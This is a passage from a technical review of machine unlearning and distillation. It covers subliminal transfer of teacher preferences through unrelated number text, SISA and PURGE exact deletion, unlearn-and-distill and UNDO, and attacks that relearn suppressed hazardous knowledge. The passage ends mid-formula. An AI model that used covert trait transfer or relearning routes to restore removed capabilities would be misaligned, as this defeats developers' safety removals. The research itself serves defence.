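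A setting that reduces one kind of leakage can increase another. *Temperature* is a number that developers use to flatten the teacher's probabilities before the student trains on them. Borkar and colleagues found that a higher temperature reduced word-for-word memorisation. But when Jagielski and colleagues tested membership inference, raising the temperature from 0.1 to 4 let them identify about four times as many of the teacher's training images at the same false-alarm rate. Students in Behrens and Zdeborová's experiments also recovered more of the hidden records at higher temperatures, up to a point, because flatter probabilities reveal more about how the teacher ranks unlikely answers.

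### Preferences passed on through unrelated text

In all the cases so far, the distillation data had something in common with the removed record. *Subliminal learning* does not require this. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) describe in *Beyond Owls* how Cloud and colleagues instructed a teacher to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A student fine-tuned on the numbers also came to prefer owls. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) reports that Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also in Qwen2.5-7B. It did not occur when teacher and student came from different base models, such as GPT-4.1 and Qwen.

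Cloud and colleagues offered a mathematical reason why shared starting weights help. A simplified version uses the squared difference between the two models' outputs. Let both models start from the same weights, and let the teacher's training change them by a small amount Δ. On any input x, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about J(x)Δ, where J(x) holds the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. One step of gradient descent towards the teacher's output, with step size η, changes the student's weights by

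δ = η J(x)ᵀ J(x) Δ

The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

Δ · δ = η ‖J(x)Δ‖² ≥ 0

So the student never moves away from the teacher's change, whatever x is about. The argument fails when the two models start from different weights, because their derivatives then differ and there is no known correspondence between their weights.

The calculation holds whatever Δ encodes, but it applies only to Δ as a whole, so it does not show that a step restores a particular memorised address. A step can overlap with the teacher's total change and still restore none of the part that stores that address.

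Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, go further and argue that subliminal learning requires shared starting weights. They added random noise to a model's weights and used the noisy model as both teacher and student. The preference passed on 1.9 times as strongly in Gemma 2B and 1.3 times as strongly in Llama 3.1 8B. They conclude that the link between a love of owls and certain numbers is largely a meaningless quirk of the weights, which a student can exploit only if it has the same quirks. The experiment supports their claim about quirks, but it doesn't show that shared starting weights are necessary, since every student started with the same weights as its teacher.

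### Tests with different starting weights

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested the claim directly, using small models whose developers had varied one aspect of pre-training at a time. Most were versions of Pythia with 160 million parameters, and others were OLMo models with a billion. The Pythia versions released as having different starting weights actually had the same ones, so the researchers retrained two models themselves.

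The researchers fine-tuned each teacher to prefer an animal, had it write number sequences, removed any sequences that broke the format, and fine-tuned a student on the rest. Control students trained on numbers from a teacher without the preference. They repeated this with many training settings and counted a run as a success if the student gave the animal a higher probability than any control did. Gains are in percentage points over the matching control.

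| Teacher and student | Successful runs | Median gain in successful runs | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 | 98.9 |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 | 85.7 |
| Pythia, different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 | 29.2 |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 | 61.1 |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 | 50.2 |
| OLMo, same starting weights, different corpus | 37% | 2.1 | 13.5 |
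| OLMo, different starting weights, same corpus | 48% | 3.4 | 14.1 |
| OLMo, both different | 37% | 2.5 | 12.2 |
| Pythia 160M and 410M | 18% | 1.9 | 44.8 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 | 18.9 |

Every row had far more successes than chance would produce. Between Pythia and OLMo, for example, 774 runs succeeded, while in simulations with no real effect the number exceeded 229 only 5% of the time. Preferences can therefore pass between models that don't share starting weights, training data or architecture, contrary to the claim that shared starting weights are required. Sharing starting weights made a large difference in Pythia, but in OLMo it helped no more than sharing the training corpus.

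The effect across models is small, though. The medians leave out the unsuccessful runs, which were the majority in every row except the two with identical models. In Pythia, many of the largest gains across models came after long training that also damaged the student's general language ability. This was not a problem in OLMo.

Tang and colleagues also used on-policy distillation, and a preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. But matching the teacher's probabilities can pass on a preference much more directly, since the teacher may raise the probability of the word "bear" in text that never mentions one. When the researchers removed animal names from the training objective, transfer from Pythia 160M to Pythia 410M almost disappeared. Transfer between identical models fell sharply, but some remained. Much of the transfer between different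 models in this setting may therefore be the same leak as in the Leeds example.

Transfer also depends on whether the teacher is larger or smaller than the student. The 160-million-parameter Pythia passed the preference to every larger Pythia up to 2.8 billion parameters but acquired little of it from any of them. This is mildly reassuring because developers usually distil from a large model to a small one, although the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia did pass the preference to smaller models.

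*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that subliminal learning is most consistent when teacher and student come from the same model, but that transfer between different models is possible if the prompts cover a broad range of subjects. The effect doesn't require LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights fixed. Tang and colleagues found transfer when they trained all the weights, although the title of *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA.

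### Skills, and the distance from a preference to a record

A preference contains little information. Specifying one of ten animals takes about 3 bits, whereas a random ten-digit telephone number takes about 33, and a single wrong digit makes the number useless. Dubiński and colleagues tested a skill that the student did not have, which is more demanding than a preference. They used 50,000 examples to train a teacher, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, to predict the outputs of a small neural network with random weights. The teacher then wrote 250,000 lists of words and answered 10,000 ordinary instructions. They removed every list and answer that contained digits or words from the task, and trained the student, a copy of the original Qwen model, on the rest.

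The student's predictions explained 38% of the variation in the random network's outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher's and 27% for a simple linear formula. The student learned about the network only from the probabilities the teacher assigned to its 32 most likely tokens. Another student, trained on the text alone, learned the answer format, but its predictions explained none of the variation.

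A second test used letter counting, which the model could already do, but poorly. Training on unrelated answers from a skilled teacher raised the student's accuracy from 27.3% to 44.1%, or to 59.8% when the researchers trained only the attention layers. The same approach failed when the teacher and student were different models. A student based on Nemotron, another company's model, scored 9.5% after learning from the Qwen teacher, compared with 9.3% for its control. Nemotron could learn the task, since it reached 80.9% when trained on it directly. The result covers only one pair of models, but it suggests that Tang and colleagues' finding for preferences may not extend to skills.

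Of the cases in these studies, the random network is the most like a memorised record, because its outputs are arbitrary and could not have been in the student's earlier training data. However, all 50,000 of the teacher's examples taught the same function, and the student learned only a rough version of it. One person's address might appear in only a handful of documents, and a rough version of it would be of little use. None of the subliminal learning experiments tested whether a student could state a specific record after training on unrelated text.

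The evidence on starting weights helps rank descendants by risk. A student trained from random weights is the least likely to acquire something through unrelated text. A student made by pruning the base and then distilling, like the Ministral models, starts from part of the base's weights. It most closely matches its teacher, and its starting weights may contain the deleted record directly. This ranking is an inference, because the subliminal-learning experiments did not include pruned students.

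## Partitioned distillation that limits how much of a student must be retrained

A developer can guarantee a deletion by retraining every part of the student that the deleted record could have influenced, even without knowing how much the student learned from its teacher. For an ordinary student, this means retraining the whole model, but a developer who divides the data and the training in advance may need to retrain only a small fraction of it.

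### How SISA deletes a record exactly

Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, developed this idea for single models. Their method, SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training), replaces one model with several:

1. Divide the training data at random into S *shards*, with each record in only one shard.
2. Train a separate model, called a *constituent*, on each shard. The constituents never exchange gradients or weights.
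3. Within each shard, add the data in R *slices*. Train on the first slice, then on the first two together, and so on, saving a checkpoint before adding each slice.
4. To answer a query, run every constituent and take a majority vote or average their probabilities.

To delete a record in slice 3 of shard 7, the developer returns that shard's constituent to the checkpoint from before slice 3, removes the record and retrains from there. Neither that checkpoint nor the other constituents had trained on the record.

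Bourtoule and colleagues require that the models left after deleting a record have the same probability distribution as models trained without it from the start. SISA meets this standard by construction, so the guarantee doesn't rest on tests of the model's behaviour. The guarantee requires that the step combining the constituents' answers learn nothing from the training data, since otherwise it would need retraining too.

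The retrained reference for this guarantee is another SISA ensemble, which may behave quite differently from a single retrained model. S K, Devarajan and colleagues (2026), in *IDSISA*, an extension of the method, deleted every cat image from CIFAR-10. The SISA ensemble's average confidence on the deleted images was 0.13, compared with 0.68 for a single model retrained without them.

With S shards, deleting one record means retraining about 1/S of the ensemble. Slicing saves less, because the developer almost always has to repeat the last stages of training, which use nearly the whole shard. With R slices per shard, the expected retraining is 2/3 + 1/(3R) of the shard's full training, so slicing alone makes a deletion at most 1.5 times faster on average.

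Bourtoule and colleagues tested 20 shards with 50 slices each. The method was 4.63 times as fast as full retraining for 8 deletions from a dataset of shopping records, and 2.45 times as fast for 18 deletions from SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the method was 1.36 times as fast for 39 deletions, and the share of images with the right label among the model's top five guesses fell by 19.45 percentage points.

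Sharding saves little retraining once a batch of deletion requests is about three times as large as the number of shards. With 20 shards and 60 random deletions handled together, each shard has about a 5% chance (0.95⁶⁰) of containing none of the deleted data.

### How ordinary distillation breaks the isolation

Suppose a developer trains a teacher with SISA and distils it into a student that also has shards, constituents and checkpoints. Each student constituent trains on *soft labels*, the probabilities that the teacher assigns to the possible answers. Ordinarily, these are averages over all the teacher's constituents.

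For example, four teacher constituents might give probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 that a picture shows the digit 3, so the soft label is their average, 0.75. The developer then deletes a record from the third constituent and retrains it, and its probability drops to 0.5, which lowers the soft label to 0.70. The labels on other pictures also change, in every shard of the student.

This change affects every student checkpoint, because even the first slice had labels from the old teacher. Every student constituent must therefore be retrained from its initial weights, even if the deleted record was never in the student's own data. *Efficient Verified Unlearning for Distillation* (Quan, Li and Montana, 2025) identifies this as the reason SISA loses its advantage in distillation. The retraining is necessary even though the shift from 0.75 to 0.70 is small and students seem to inherit little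 text word for word, because exact deletion allows no remaining influence.

### How PURGE assigns teachers to students

As a remedy, Quan and colleagues propose PURGE (Partitioned Unlearning with Retraining Guarantee for Ensembles), in which each teacher constituent teaches only one student constituent. With M teachers and N students, each student has its own group of c = M/N teachers.

The student's data arrive in *c* chunks, each made up of *r* slices. The student's first teacher labels chunk 1, the first two teachers label chunk 2, and so on until all *c* teachers label the last chunk. When several teachers label a chunk, PURGE averages their probabilities. A checkpoint saved after chunk 2 therefore depends only on the first two teachers.

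When someone's record must be deleted from teacher number *l* of student *k*, the developer takes four steps:

1. Delete the record from that teacher constituent with SISA.
2. Recompute the soft labels for chunks *l* to *c*, which are the only ones the teacher helped to produce.
3. Return student *k* to the checkpoint saved before chunk *l*.
4. Retrain it from chunk *l* onwards on the new labels.

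The other N − 1 student constituents stay as they are.

A record may also be in the student's own data. If it is in the chunk that begins with the affected teacher, the developer leaves it out in step 4 with almost no extra work. If it is in the shard of another student constituent, that constituent needs a separate SISA deletion, so two constituents need partial retraining. A developer who uses one dataset for both teacher and student can avoid the second retraining by aligning the teacher and student shards in advance.

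### Deriving the speed-up

The derivation assumes that training time is proportional to the number of examples processed, and that every stage runs for the same number of epochs, e. Stage *j* trains on the first *j* slices, so it costs *j* × e slice-passes, where a slice-pass is one pass over one slice. A student constituent has *cr* stages, and training it in full costs

e × (1 + 2 + … + cr) = e × cr(cr + 1)/2

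After a deletion from teacher *l*, the student repeats stages (l − 1)r + 1 to cr. The cost is

K(l) = e × [(l − 1)r + 1 + cr] × [cr − (l − 1)r] / 2

If the deletion is equally likely to affect any teacher, the average of K(l) over the *c* teachers is

K̄ = e × r(c + 1)[(4c − 1)r + 3] / 12

The naive method retrains all N constituents in full. Dividing its cost by K̄ gives

speed-up = N × 6c(cr + 1) / {(c + 1)[(4c − 1)r + 3]}

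This equals the published formula, N(6c²r + 6c)/(4c²r + 3cr + 3c − r + 3), with the denominator factored.

With 4 student constituents, 4 teachers for each, 1 slice per chunk and e = 1, training one student takes 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10 slice-passes. The naive method therefore always needs 4 × 10 = 40.

| Teacher that held the record | Slice-passes repeated | Speed-up over the naive method |
|---|---|---|
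| 1 | 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 2 + 3 + 4 = 9 | 4.4 |
| 3 | 3 + 4 = 7 | 5.7 |
| 4 | 4 | 10.0 |

The average cost is 30/4 = 7.5 slice-passes, and 40/7.5 = 5.33. The published formula agrees, giving 4 × 120/90 = 5.33.

Most of this speed-up comes from retraining one student instead of four. The checkpoints contribute the remaining factor of 1.33, which can approach but never reach 1.5, however many chunks there are. With 16 students, one for each of the 16 teachers, the speed-up would be 16, but each student would have a quarter as much data to learn from.

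Using more slices per chunk slightly reduces the benefit. With four slices instead of one, the speed-up in the example falls to 5.18. But deletions from the student's own data become faster, because the developer has more checkpoints to return to.

### Measured speed and accuracy

Quan and colleagues measured retraining times on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They used 32 teacher constituents, varied the number of student constituents from 1 to 32, and sent 100 deletion requests one at a time to randomly chosen teachers. The measured speed-ups followed the formula closely and reached about 32 times with 32 student constituents. Small differences arose because the researchers rounded the number of epochs per stage up to a whole number.

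These times leave out the teacher's retraining, which both methods need, and the time to recompute soft labels. If the teacher ensemble takes as long to train as the student ensemble, retraining one constituent of each takes 2/32 of the time needed to train one full ensemble, while the naive method takes 33/32. The overall speed-up is then 16.5 rather than 32. If the teacher takes ten times as long to train as the student, which is plausible when a developer distils a large model into a small one, the overall speed-up is 3.8.

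Handling requests in batches would also reduce the speed-up. By the same reasoning as for SISA, 32 random requests processed together would affect about 20 of the 32 students, while the naive method would retrain its student once for the whole batch. The speed-up in student retraining would therefore be about 1.6.

PURGE was about as accurate as naive SISA distillation. With 32 teachers and 32 students, PURGE scored 97.16% on MNIST and the naive method scored 97.08%. On SVHN, PURGE scored 83.09% and the naive method 83.44%. Results were also similar when the students had only 10%, 20% or 50% of the data.

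The growing teacher groups matter for accuracy but not for speed. If a single teacher labelled each chunk, a deletion would still send the student back to the same checkpoint, but the labels would change abruptly from one chunk to the next. With 32 teachers and one student, this simpler version scored 7.35 points below the naive student on SVHN, compared with 0.18 points below for PURGE.

Every method performed poorly on CIFAR-100. The teacher ensemble reached 30.5% accuracy, and both kinds of student reached about 26–27% with 32 constituents. Dividing the 50,000 training images among 32 constituents leaves each with about 16 images per class. PURGE therefore performed about as well as a baseline that sharding had already weakened.

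### When constituents teach one another

PURGE limits retraining after a deletion because influence passes only from each teacher to one student. S K and colleagues studied an ensemble whose shards teach each other. In their method, a shard that needs retraining also learns from the averaged outputs of the unaffected shards, which recovers some of the accuracy lost to sharding.

This is safe for one deletion request but complicates the next. Suppose shard 5 helps to retrain shard 2, and someone later asks for a record in shard 5 to be deleted. Shard 2 must then be retrained too, along with any shard that shard 2 has since helped to retrain.

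S K and colleagues find every affected shard by keeping a graph with an arrow from each teaching shard to the shard it taught. After a request, they collect every shard reachable from those that held the deleted data. They restore each one to a checkpoint saved before that data first influenced it, then retrain it using only shards outside the collection as teachers. No path leads from the deleted data to those teachers, so they cannot reintroduce its influence. Repeating this argument for each request proves the guarantee for any sequence of deletions.

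S K and colleagues guarantee that no deleted record is a direct or indirect input to the final weights, a property they call *causal exactness*. They do not claim that the weights have the same distribution as if the record had never existed, because the set of teachers depends on which deletions took place. A PURGE student should also meet this stricter condition, since its retraining follows the same schedule it would have followed without the record.

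The extra retraining can be large. One stress test used ten shards and eight successive deletion requests, each concentrated on particular classes of CIFAR-10. Five requests required retraining shards beyond those that held the data, and two required retraining all ten. On average, a request directly affected 6 shards and required retraining 7.6. However, the published log has a gap, because it shows no arrows after the first request even though the second one spread to other shards.

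Another result is hard to reconcile with exact deletion. After the removal of all cats, the ensemble still labelled 12.3% of cat images correctly, although a model trained without that class should almost never predict it. This gives some reason to doubt that the deletion in the experiment was carried out as described, though the proof does not depend on it.

The graph also applies to families with several generations, in which each student teaches the next. If a developer partitioned only the first distillation, every constituent of the next generation would learn from the whole ensemble before it, so one deletion would again affect them all. Each generation would need its own one-way assignment of teachers to students.

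### Using the structure for real descendants

PURGE only works if, before a deletion request arrives, the developer has split the teacher and the student into parts, saved the checkpoints and recorded which teacher labelled which chunk. If an existing student was distilled from one ordinary teacher, the first deletion would require rebuilding everything from scratch.

Storage is a smaller obstacle. S K and colleagues report that 100 checkpoints of an 11-million-parameter network, from ten shards with ten slices each, take about 4.5 gigabytes. For a 3-billion-parameter student stored at two bytes per weight, 100 checkpoints would take 600 gigabytes.

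The compute needed to run an ensemble is a more serious drawback. Developers usually distil to get a model that takes little compute to run, but a student with 32 constituents has to run all 32 for each query. A language model that averaged its constituents' probabilities would have to run them all for every token. Distilling the ensemble into one small model would solve this, but that model would depend on every constituent, so each deletion would require retraining it in full.

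One person's data may also be spread over many shards. If 20 records about someone are distributed at random among 32 teachers, an average of about 15 teachers will receive at least one. With one student per teacher, about 15 students would then need retraining. A developer could prevent this by putting all of a person's records in the same shard, if the developer can link them to that person in advance.

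None of the three studies tested a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. Splitting the data is likely to hurt a language model more than a classifier of handwritten digits. If a distillation run of one trillion tokens were divided among 32 students, each would train on about 31 billion.

Bourtoule and colleagues reduced the loss of accuracy on CIFAR-100 by starting every constituent model from a network pretrained on ImageNet. With ten shards, accuracy was about 4 points below that of an undivided model. But the deletion guarantee does not cover the pretraining data, so it would not apply to students that start from a pruned copy of a base model trained on the forget set.

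## Distilling a new model from an unlearned teacher

A developer who did not partition the training in advance can still distill a new student from an unlearned model. This method carries no guarantee, so only tests can provide evidence that it works. In the most direct test, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025, *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*) unlearned several models, distilled new students from them, and compared how quickly each model relearned the removed material.

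### Oracle matching

In their first experiment, they trained an original model on both the retain and forget data, and an oracle, the ideal target for unlearning, on the retain data alone. They then trained two students to match the oracle's outputs, one starting as a copy of the original model and the other from random weights.

| | Language | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | 100 million parameters | 300 million parameters |
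| Retain data | English web text | Addition and subtraction |
| Forget data | Korean web text | Multiplication and division |
| Original model's training | 1 billion tokens of each language | 1,000 steps on all four operations and English text |
| Oracle's training | 1 billion tokens of English | 1,000 steps, with more English in place of the forget data |
| Relearning data | About 8 million tokens of Korean | About 2 million tokens of multiplication, division and English |

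The students trained on both kinds of text, minimising the KL divergence between their next-token predictions and the oracle's. The divergence fell almost to zero for both students, so all three models behaved alike in normal use. Lee and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on forget data for 500 steps at each of ten learning rates. At each point in the fine-tuning, they used the result from the learning rate that had restored the most capability.

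The student that started with the original model's weights relearned the forget data rapidly, while the student that started with random weights relearned it about as slowly as the oracle did.

The two-unit network from the first section shows how this can happen. Setting the base's first output weight to 0 removes A from the output, but unit 1 still responds to A with strength 1. Training a fresh student on the same outputs (0 for A, 1 for B) doesn't require a unit that responds to A, though one might happen to respond with strength 0.1. If an attacker then trains the output weights to give 1 for A, each weight changes in proportion to its unit's response to A, and the effect of that change on the output is also proportional to the response. The output for A therefore rises at a rate of 1 × 1 = 1 in the edited base and 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 in the fresh student, which is 100 times slower.

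This result limits what rerunning unlearning on a descendant can achieve. An unlearning objective computed from the descendant's outputs can at best make them match the oracle's, and here even a near-perfect match left the capability easy to restore. The same should hold when a developer trains an existing descendant to copy the unlearned base's outputs, although Lee and colleagues did not test this.

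### Three ways to unlearn the teacher

A developer normally has no oracle to copy. For their second experiment, Lee and colleagues unlearned the original model with three existing objectives:

- *Gradient difference* (GradDiff) minimises −L_forget + L_retain, where both terms are the ordinary next-token loss.
- *Maximizing entropy* (MaxEnt) minimises L_uniform + L_retain. L_uniform is the KL divergence that pushes the model's predictions on forget text towards a uniform distribution, in which every token is equally likely.
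- *Representation misdirection for unlearning* (RMU) minimises L_misdirect + L_preserve. Both terms are mean squared errors on internal activations, and the target for forget text is a random direction.

The original model's loss on Korean text was 3.47. MaxEnt raised it to 12.38, close to the 12.45 that a model would get by guessing uniformly among the 256,000 tokens in Gemma's vocabulary. GradDiff raised it to about 35, so the model assigned real Korean text a far lower probability than uniform guessing would. Loss on English hardly changed, rising from 4.94 to 4.99 with MaxEnt and to 5.08 with GradDiff.

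The results depended heavily on the learning rate. The table shows accuracy after ten steps of GradDiff on the arithmetic model, which began at about 87% on both kinds of problem.

| Learning rate | Addition and subtraction | Multiplication and division |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000007 | 90.8% | 83.3% |
| 0.000008 | 81.5% | 1.5% |
| 0.00002 | 18.3% | 0% |
| 0.00003 | 80.3% | 28.0% |

A developer who reran this objective on a dozen descendants might have to repeat such a search for each, while regeneration would require only one search, on the base.

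### Unlearning alone compared with unlearning and distilling

Lee and colleagues then distilled each unlearned model into a randomly initialized student with the same architecture. They trained the student on the original model's pretraining text for the same number of steps as the original pretraining. They call this procedure *Unlearn-and-Distill*.

With all three objectives and in both settings, the distilled student relearned more slowly than the unlearned model it came from, and in some cases nearly as slowly as the oracle. The attack was strong. The 8 million tokens of Korean equal 0.8% of the Korean in the original model's pretraining, and even the arithmetic oracle reached about 50% after the attack, according to the researchers' blog post, also titled *distillation robustifies unlearning*.

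This experiment is the closest any study comes to comparing rerunning with regenerating. The unlearned model represents a descendant on which the developer reran the objective, and the new student represents a regenerated one. But the unlearned model had learned Korean from Korean text, whereas an existing student would have learned it at least partly from its teacher's predictions. The experiment did not include such a student, but unlearning would probably be just as shallow in it, because it too would have built internal structure for Korean.

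How well the student resists relearning also depends on how well the teacher has unlearned. On the arithmetic task, RMU left the teacher with 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction and 6.8% on multiplication and division, while MaxEnt left it with 80% and 1.3%. The RMU student resisted relearning better than its teacher but less well than the other students. Lee and colleagues suggest that distillation is less effective when the teacher balances forgetting and retaining poorly.

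Unlearning too aggressively can also make a model a poor teacher. *DUET* (2026), which distills from a teacher steered by a prompt, tested a teacher unlearned by gradient ascent. The student forgot poorly and lost much of its general knowledge. Training the student to copy this teacher's outputs only on the forget data improved forgetting, but the student still did worse than one distilled from the prompt-steered teacher.

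A low score on the forget set does not show that a teacher is safe to distil from. In one small test, Lee and colleagues made a story-writing model unlearn the ability to tell stories involving trees, then distilled it. They report in a blog post that the student was vulnerable to relearning, and that filtering the training data would have avoided this. They suspect that a teacher can stop showing a capability while its probabilities still carry the information a student needs to acquire it. Stories with trees closely resemble other stories, so they are harder to separate out than Korean is from English. In this respect, a record about one person is more like a story with trees than like Korean text.

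### Whether the student needs to see the forget data

The students in these experiments received the forget text as input during distillation. Half of the language students' data was Korean, although the unlearned teacher's predictions replaced the real next tokens as training targets. This text did not need labels. Labelling less than 0.01% of the pretraining data was enough to unlearn the teacher, which Lee and colleagues consider an advantage over filtering, because filtering requires checking all of the data.

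For an erasure request, this has the same drawback as rerunning, because the developer must keep using the records. The obvious solution seems to be to unlearn the records in the teacher and also leave them out of the distillation set, but the experiments did not test that combination.

Fabien Roger, another unlearning researcher, questioned whether the teacher needs to unlearn at all in the discussion of the post. He argued that an RMU model roughly produces noise on text it recognises as harmful and behaves normally elsewhere, so distilling from it would be much like training a classifier to find the harmful text and skipping that text during distillation. The researchers replied that skipping text does not stop leaks like the one in the Leeds example, whereas unlearning also changes the teacher's predictions on harmless sentences. Roger was only about 60% confident in his view, and neither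 side had run an experiment to settle the question.

*Data Unlearning via Inverse Distillation* (2026) combines unlearning and distillation for image generators. It starts from a teacher trained on all the data and removes a class while distilling, using only the teacher and samples of that class. The experiments removed single classes from MNIST and CIFAR-10. One baseline is a student distilled from a teacher retrained on the retain set, which is the proper reference for a regenerated descendant. The student with random starting weights was the equivalent reference in the oracle-matching experiment.

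### UNDO: damaging the weights instead of replacing them

Distilling from random weights took as many steps as pretraining. To reduce the cost, Lee and colleagues proposed *UNDO* (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs), which starts the student from a damaged copy of the unlearned model:

θ_perturbed = (1 − α) θ_suppressed + α β N

θ_suppressed holds the unlearned model's weights, and N is random noise of the kind used to initialise a new network. The mixing coefficient α, between 0 and 1, sets how much to damage those weights, and β scales the noise. With α = 0 the student starts as a copy of the unlearned model, and with α = β = 1 it starts from random weights. Distillation then repairs the student until it recovers 95% of the teacher's performance on retain data or has trained on the whole pretraining set once.

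The main tests used β = 0.1. With α = 0.6, a weight of 0.5 and a noise value of 0.2 combine to give 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.212, so nearly all the damage comes from shrinking the weights. Dividing the damaged weights by 0.4 would give back the unlearned weights plus 0.15 N, so the noise step alone destroys little information. It stops the model from working, but the distillation that follows has to overwrite the old structure.

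Lee and colleagues measured robustness on a scale where 0 is the relearning resistance of the unlearned model and 1 is that of the oracle. Robustness and the number of steps needed for repair both rose with α. On Korean, robustness rose roughly linearly, and even α = 0.2 helped noticeably. Arithmetic needed α of at least 0.55 for a meaningful improvement. Changing β made much less difference.

With α = 0.6, repair used about 35% of the pretraining data for language and 20% for arithmetic. These students resisted relearning better than models trained with two earlier defences, sharpness-aware minimization and RepNoise. Sharpness-aware minimization looks for weights that can change slightly without changing the model's outputs much. RepNoise adds noise to the model's internal representations of forget data.

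At its strongest setting, UNDO was as robust as retraining from scratch and took 60–80% of the computation. However, Lee and colleagues measured computation in training steps, and each distillation step must also run the teacher. By the usual estimate, running the teacher takes a third as much computation as training a model of the same size. Including it would raise the figure to about 80–107%, leaving little or no saving.

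Roger called the results underwhelming because even 50% robustness took about 30% of the computation needed to train from scratch. He had hoped for near-perfect robustness with 1% of that computation. The researchers replied that the percentages are more useful for comparing noise levels than as forecasts, since large developers may have faster ways to distil. They were surprised that full distillation took as long as pretraining. They suggested that the distillation temperature of 1 might have slowed distillation, or that they had stopped pretraining too early and so underestimated the computation it needs.

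Roger did accept one practical use for UNDO, as a trial run. A developer could use it with about 10% of the computation to check a deletion before running a full distillation.

### The weaker result on Gemma-2-2B

Lee and colleagues also tried UNDO on Gemma-2-2B, which Google pretrained on 2 trillion tokens. They removed hazardous biology or cybersecurity knowledge with MaxEnt or RMU, shrank the weights with α = 0.25 and β = 0, and repaired the model by distillation. They then attacked it with several mixtures of relearning data, question formats and learning rates. UNDO slowed relearning of the WMDP questions in every configuration.

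It also lowered MMLU accuracy by 4.88% on average. Other methods achieved a similar balance between general ability and resistance to relearning, so UNDO's clear advantage on the small models disappeared. Stronger damage was worse still:

| α | MMLU accuracy after repair |
|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 55% |
| 0.25 | 49% |
| 0.35 | 37% |
| 0.6 | 25% |

Guessing on MMLU gives 25%, so the setting that worked best in the comparisons on small models left Gemma with no measurable knowledge.

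Lee and colleagues attribute this to insufficient repair. They distilled on 300 million tokens, or 0.015% of Gemma's pretraining data, and had no access to the original text. If Gemma needed the same 20–35% of its pretraining data as the small models, repair at α = 0.6 would take 400 to 700 billion tokens. The explanation is plausible, but it also means nobody has shown the method working at full strength on a model of practical size.

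### Later tests of relearning

In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (November 2026), Marosi and Antal repeated the central comparison on different tasks. They trained models to predict chess moves and studied the skill of replying legally to check, a direct attack on the king. Some models never received any training signal for those replies. Others learned the skill and then lost it when the researchers applied gradient ascent or RMU, or withdrew the training signal.

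They compared models that gave legal replies the same total probability before relearning. Models that had never had the skill needed 5 to 20 times as many tokens to learn it as models that had lost it. This agrees with oracle matching, although the models had equal scores rather than identical outputs. The gap was smaller for grammatical agreement in web text, where models that had never had the skill needed 0.8 to 2.7 times as many tokens, partly because the removal methods had not brought the other models down to the same starting level.

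Relearning did not require the forget data. When Marosi and Antal resumed ordinary training without any signal for replies to check, models unlearned by gradient ascent recovered most of the skill within 12 steps. Their scores rose to between 0.81 and 0.91 out of 1, while the scores of models that had never had the skill changed by less than 0.03. Fine-tuning an unlearned descendant on harmless data could therefore restore what the unlearning had suppressed.

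The same study complicates the use of relearning speed as a test. Chess models that had never been taught the skill could learn it with less than 1% of the tokens needed when starting from random weights, or 3–7.5% counting a short warm-up. The amount fell as the models improved at everything else. In a 7-billion-parameter model trained on only 3% of the usual documents about the programming language Rust, Marosi and Antal closed half the gap in predicting Rust terms with 2.1% of the tokens normally needed. A relearning test therefore needs to compare the regenerated student with a clean model of similar general ability.

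General ability should help less with arbitrary facts. Marosi and Antal found that the 7-billion-parameter model needed 12 times as many tokens to learn a scrambled list of capital cities as to learn the true list. Part of this difference may arise because the scrambled list conflicted with correct answers the model had already learned. Still, a clean model cannot work out a stranger's telephone number, so unusually fast relearning of one would be stronger evidence of a trace than fast relearning of a skill.

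*Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (Zhou, 2026) provides evidence on single facts. Zhou taught Qwen2.5-1.5B invented facts, each linking a name to one of eight possible answers. A control version saw the same names and answers but never the links between them. Zhou then trained both versions on about 3,000 other new facts, which made the first version forget much of what it had learned. The first version relearned the links faster than the control learned them, and needed about 18% fewer updates than for facts it had never seen.

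An 18% saving is far smaller than the fivefold or greater gap in chess. The two are not directly comparable, because Zhou's model forgot only partly and by accident, and a single fact takes few updates to learn anyway. Relearning also means something different for a single record, since an attacker who can fine-tune a model on someone's address already knows the address. A more realistic test would fine-tune on half the deleted records and check whether the other half returned.

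### Why rerunning can give different results on each descendant

The effect of an unlearning objective depends on what the model learned and when. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) tested models that had gone through the same training stages in different orders. Results differed by as much as 20% for Llama 13B and Qwen 14B, depending on how recently the model had learned the forget set. Changing the learning rate or its schedule did not remove the effect. Descendants of one base model also differ in how recently they learned the forget set, because each had its own training after the base learned it.

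Objectives that only suppress the forget text also have no natural stopping point. In *Unlearning by Extrapolating a Shrink-and-Heal Lookahead*, Luong and Chen (2026) tested six unlearning methods at five learning rates on data about fictitious authors. Their privacy score is 0 for the oracle, about −100 before unlearning, and positive when the forget set is less familiar to the model than text it has never seen. The score for negative preference optimization rose from −100 to +52 as the learning rate increased. Such overshooting can reveal that a record was in the training data. GradDiff's loss of 35 on Korean suggests the same problem, which a student distilled from such a teacher might copy.

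Luong and Chen propose an estimate of where to stop. If θ_b holds a model's weights before fine-tuning and θ those after it, they compute

Π(θ) = Heal(θ − ρ(θ − θ_b))

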